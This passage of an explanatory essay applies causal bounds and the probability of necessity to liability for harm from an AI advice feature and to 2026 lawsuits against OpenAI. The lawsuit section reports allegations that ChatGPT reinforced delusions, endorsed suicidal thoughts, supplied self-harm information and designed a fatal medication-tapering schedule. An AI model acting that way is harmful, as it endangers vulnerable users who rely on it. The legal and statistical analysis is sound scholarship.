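An experienced investor who relied on the figure for all users would win, even though the records of experienced investors do not support the claim. A novice has a much stronger case than that figure suggests.

*Causality and Association* (2007), which compares statistical and legal approaches, argues that neither scientists nor lawyers would accept a single cut-off for a whole population. Placing the claimant in the right subgroup makes the all-or-nothing rule much less harsh. The paper also notes that changes to the law of negligence let courts consider policy, so a defendant can be liable even when the risk ratio is below 2.

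Finer groups help only if the people in them resemble the claimant. Corradi and Musio require that the claimant's outcome with the exposure be comparable with the outcomes of exposed people in the data who share her characteristics, and that her unseen outcome without it be comparable with the outcomes of unexposed people like her. They want trials to record what people would have chosen, to make such comparisons possible.

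Even with perfect subgroups, the company could pay the wrong total. If PN were exactly 0.60 for every user, it would pay for all 30,000 losses after causing 18,000. If PN were 0.40, it would pay for none after causing 12,000. Paying each claimant in proportion to PN would correct the total, but if the court knew only that PN was between 0.60 and 1, it would still have to choose a proportion.

Courts also have some freedom to choose the alternative. Dawid and colleagues describe lawsuits in which governments sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies could argue that smokers die early and so save health services money. Courts have usually refused to hear that defence, and have instead compared the actual costs with those of a world where people live just as long but are healthier. Choosing that comparison was a policy decision that could not have been derived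 from any dataset.

### The chatbot lawsuits in late 2026

Lawsuits against chatbot makers are now testing how courts apply these ideas to AI. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI as *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. In July, the plaintiffs' lawyers told the court that such lawsuits could soon grow from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*).

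States have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June and eight others on 14 October. The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). That charge depends less on whether a particular person would have died anyway. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that another company, Character.AI, has settled, and that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots under Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But on 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

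The best-known argument about causation concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". OpenAI said he had reported suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Fortune (2025), plaintiffs in seven other lawsuits stress that ChatGPT harmed even people with no earlier mental health problems.

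Both sides are arguing about how high the risk of suicide would have been without the chatbot. Earlier suicidal thoughts raise that risk, which tends to lower PN, and their absence does the reverse. But a high risk is not a certainty, so OpenAI's evidence about Raine's history cannot by itself show that he would have died anyway. Good health beforehand also doesn't prove that a person would have lived without the chatbot. No published dataset gives the rate of suicide among comparable people with and without access to ChatGPT, so on statistics alone PN could be anywhere from 0 to 1. Juries will probably have to rely on the conversations, medical records and witnesses.

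Other cases involve a different exposure. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, victims and their families sued OpenAI for failing to warn the police about the alleged shooter, and people who were present filed thirty more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). The relevant comparison is with what would have happened if the company had called the police, which a trial that withheld ChatGPT from some users would not measure.

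OpenAI can also defend itself without disputing causation. In a case about a shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court agrees, PN becomes irrelevant.

The causal chain looks shorter in a lawsuit over the death of a woman with epilepsy. Her parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The court would still need to know whether she would have reduced her dose without the schedule.

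The harm event matters as much as the exposure. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself. The state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to the killing, and a federal case concerns whether it contributed to his suicide. In April 2026 a federal judge let the federal case continue because the state case might not resolve it (Daily Journal, 2026). The two deaths could have different values of PN even though they involve the same conversations.

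"Contributed to" also sounds weaker than "but for". *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that California's test for negligence is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. In most cases, this test still excludes harm that would have happened anyway. The main exception is when each of two causes would have been enough on its own to cause the harm, such as when two assistants give the same disastrous advice.

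### Who gains from a wide range

When a claimant must prove causation, a wide range benefits the company. With the audit, PN is between 0.40 and 1, and the claimant may lose even though most of the range is above one half. The company can keep the range wide by not tracing people, and keep the lower end at zero by launching a feature to everyone without a control group.

If a regulator instead required the company to prove that its feature caused fewer than 15,000 losses, the same audit would not be enough, and the company would have a reason to collect more data.

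Courts could also reverse the burden of proof in lawsuits, but a complete reversal would go too far. Even with complete records, the upper end of PN is still 1, so even a careful company could never show that PN was below one half. A fairer rule would separate the records the company could have collected from the outcomes nobody can see. The court would resolve doubt about missing records against the company, but the claimant would still have to rely on the lower end of PN.

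| Records | Most losses consistent with them (users; non-users) | Lower end of PN under this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Log and assumed reporting rates | 50,000; 40,000 | 1.00 |
| Log and audit | 37,500; 35,000 | 0.87 |
| Complete | 30,000; 28,000 | 0.60 |

Each improvement in the records would then help the company. The rule would be harsh on a small firm that could not trace its customers, so it should cover only records that a firm could have collected at a reasonable cost. A company with a million customers can reasonably afford to check about 9,000 people.

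### The case for and against bounds

Manski bases his case for bounds on what he calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which says that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. He uses the term "dueling certitudes" for exact predictions that contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions. The advice example could easily produce them. The company's expert, using only the trial, would report a PN of 0.2, while the claimant's expert, treating the log as complete, would report 0.92.

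The best reply to Manski is that somebody must still judge which assumptions are credible. He concedes that the term may defy deep definition, and notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* defines "credible" and "believable" in terms of each other. The company's limits of 5% and 30% on the reporting rate were judgements too. But if an analyst adds assumptions one at a time, a reader who rejects one can go back to the range before it, which a single estimate does not allow.

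Cochran's complaint that bounds are too wide to use is often right about a single weak dataset. The incident log alone is useless for deciding who caused what. But several wide ranges can combine into a narrow one. In an example of Manski's, records from three doctors give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for a patient's chance of survival. If patients' chances are the same with each doctor, the true chance must lie in all three ranges, so the two widest ranges narrow it to 50–60%.

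Researchers who insist on a single number often change the question to one that has a single answer. For example, they may estimate the net effect instead of the share harmed.

A stronger objection, from Bayesians, is that bounds treat the extremes of a range the same as the middle, even when an extreme requires several unlikely things to happen together. With the audit, the lower end of PN is 0.40 only if users' and non-users' losses are both at their minimum. Epidemiologists often use quantitative bias analysis instead, which assigns probabilities to unknowns such as reporting rates and recalculates the result many times. If every number of losses within the audit's limits is equally likely, and users' and non-users' losses are independent, the lower end of PN has a 95% chance of being above one half. A court might reasonably find that probability more useful than a range of 0.40 to 1.

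The result depends heavily on those probabilities. If an expert for the company believed that both reporting rates were in the top quarter of the audit's ranges, the 95% would fall to about 7%. More follow-up could settle that disagreement. But how far the true PN lies above the lower end of its range depends on how many users the feature protected from harm, and more data of this kind would not correct a bad guess about that number. The analyst should therefore report the bounds first, and then any probabilities, with the reasons for them and the result under a less favourable set of probabilities.

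### What a report of bounds should state

A report should give enough detail for a reader to reject one assumption and still use the rest. It should leave out the midpoint of the range, which readers would mistake for a best estimate. This template is filled in for the company's audit, with a trial control group of 10,000 people.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Attributable count, and PN for users with a loss |
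| Harm event | A financial loss above the set size within 90 days |
| Alternative | Whatever people do without the feature |
| Population | 1,000,000 customers, of whom 300,000 are users |
| Data | Trial control group; random check of about 1,000 users and 8,000 non-users; incident log |
| Assumptions | The trial and the check cover the same population, period and model version; the company traced everyone in both; the feature did not affect the control group |
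| Range | 10,000 to 37,500 losses; PN 0.40 to 1 |
| Range with the control group's sampling error (usual 95% interval) | About 6,200 to 37,500 losses; PN 0.25 to 1 |
| Range under a stronger assumption | 10,000 to 32,500 losses, if the feature spared no users |
| What sets the ends | Lower: losses in all three groups. Upper: users' losses |
| Questions settled | The feature caused more than 5,000 losses and fewer than 40,000 |
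| Questions still open | Whether it caused more than 15,000; whether PN is above one half |
| Who could narrow the range | The company, by tracing more customers and enlarging the control group |
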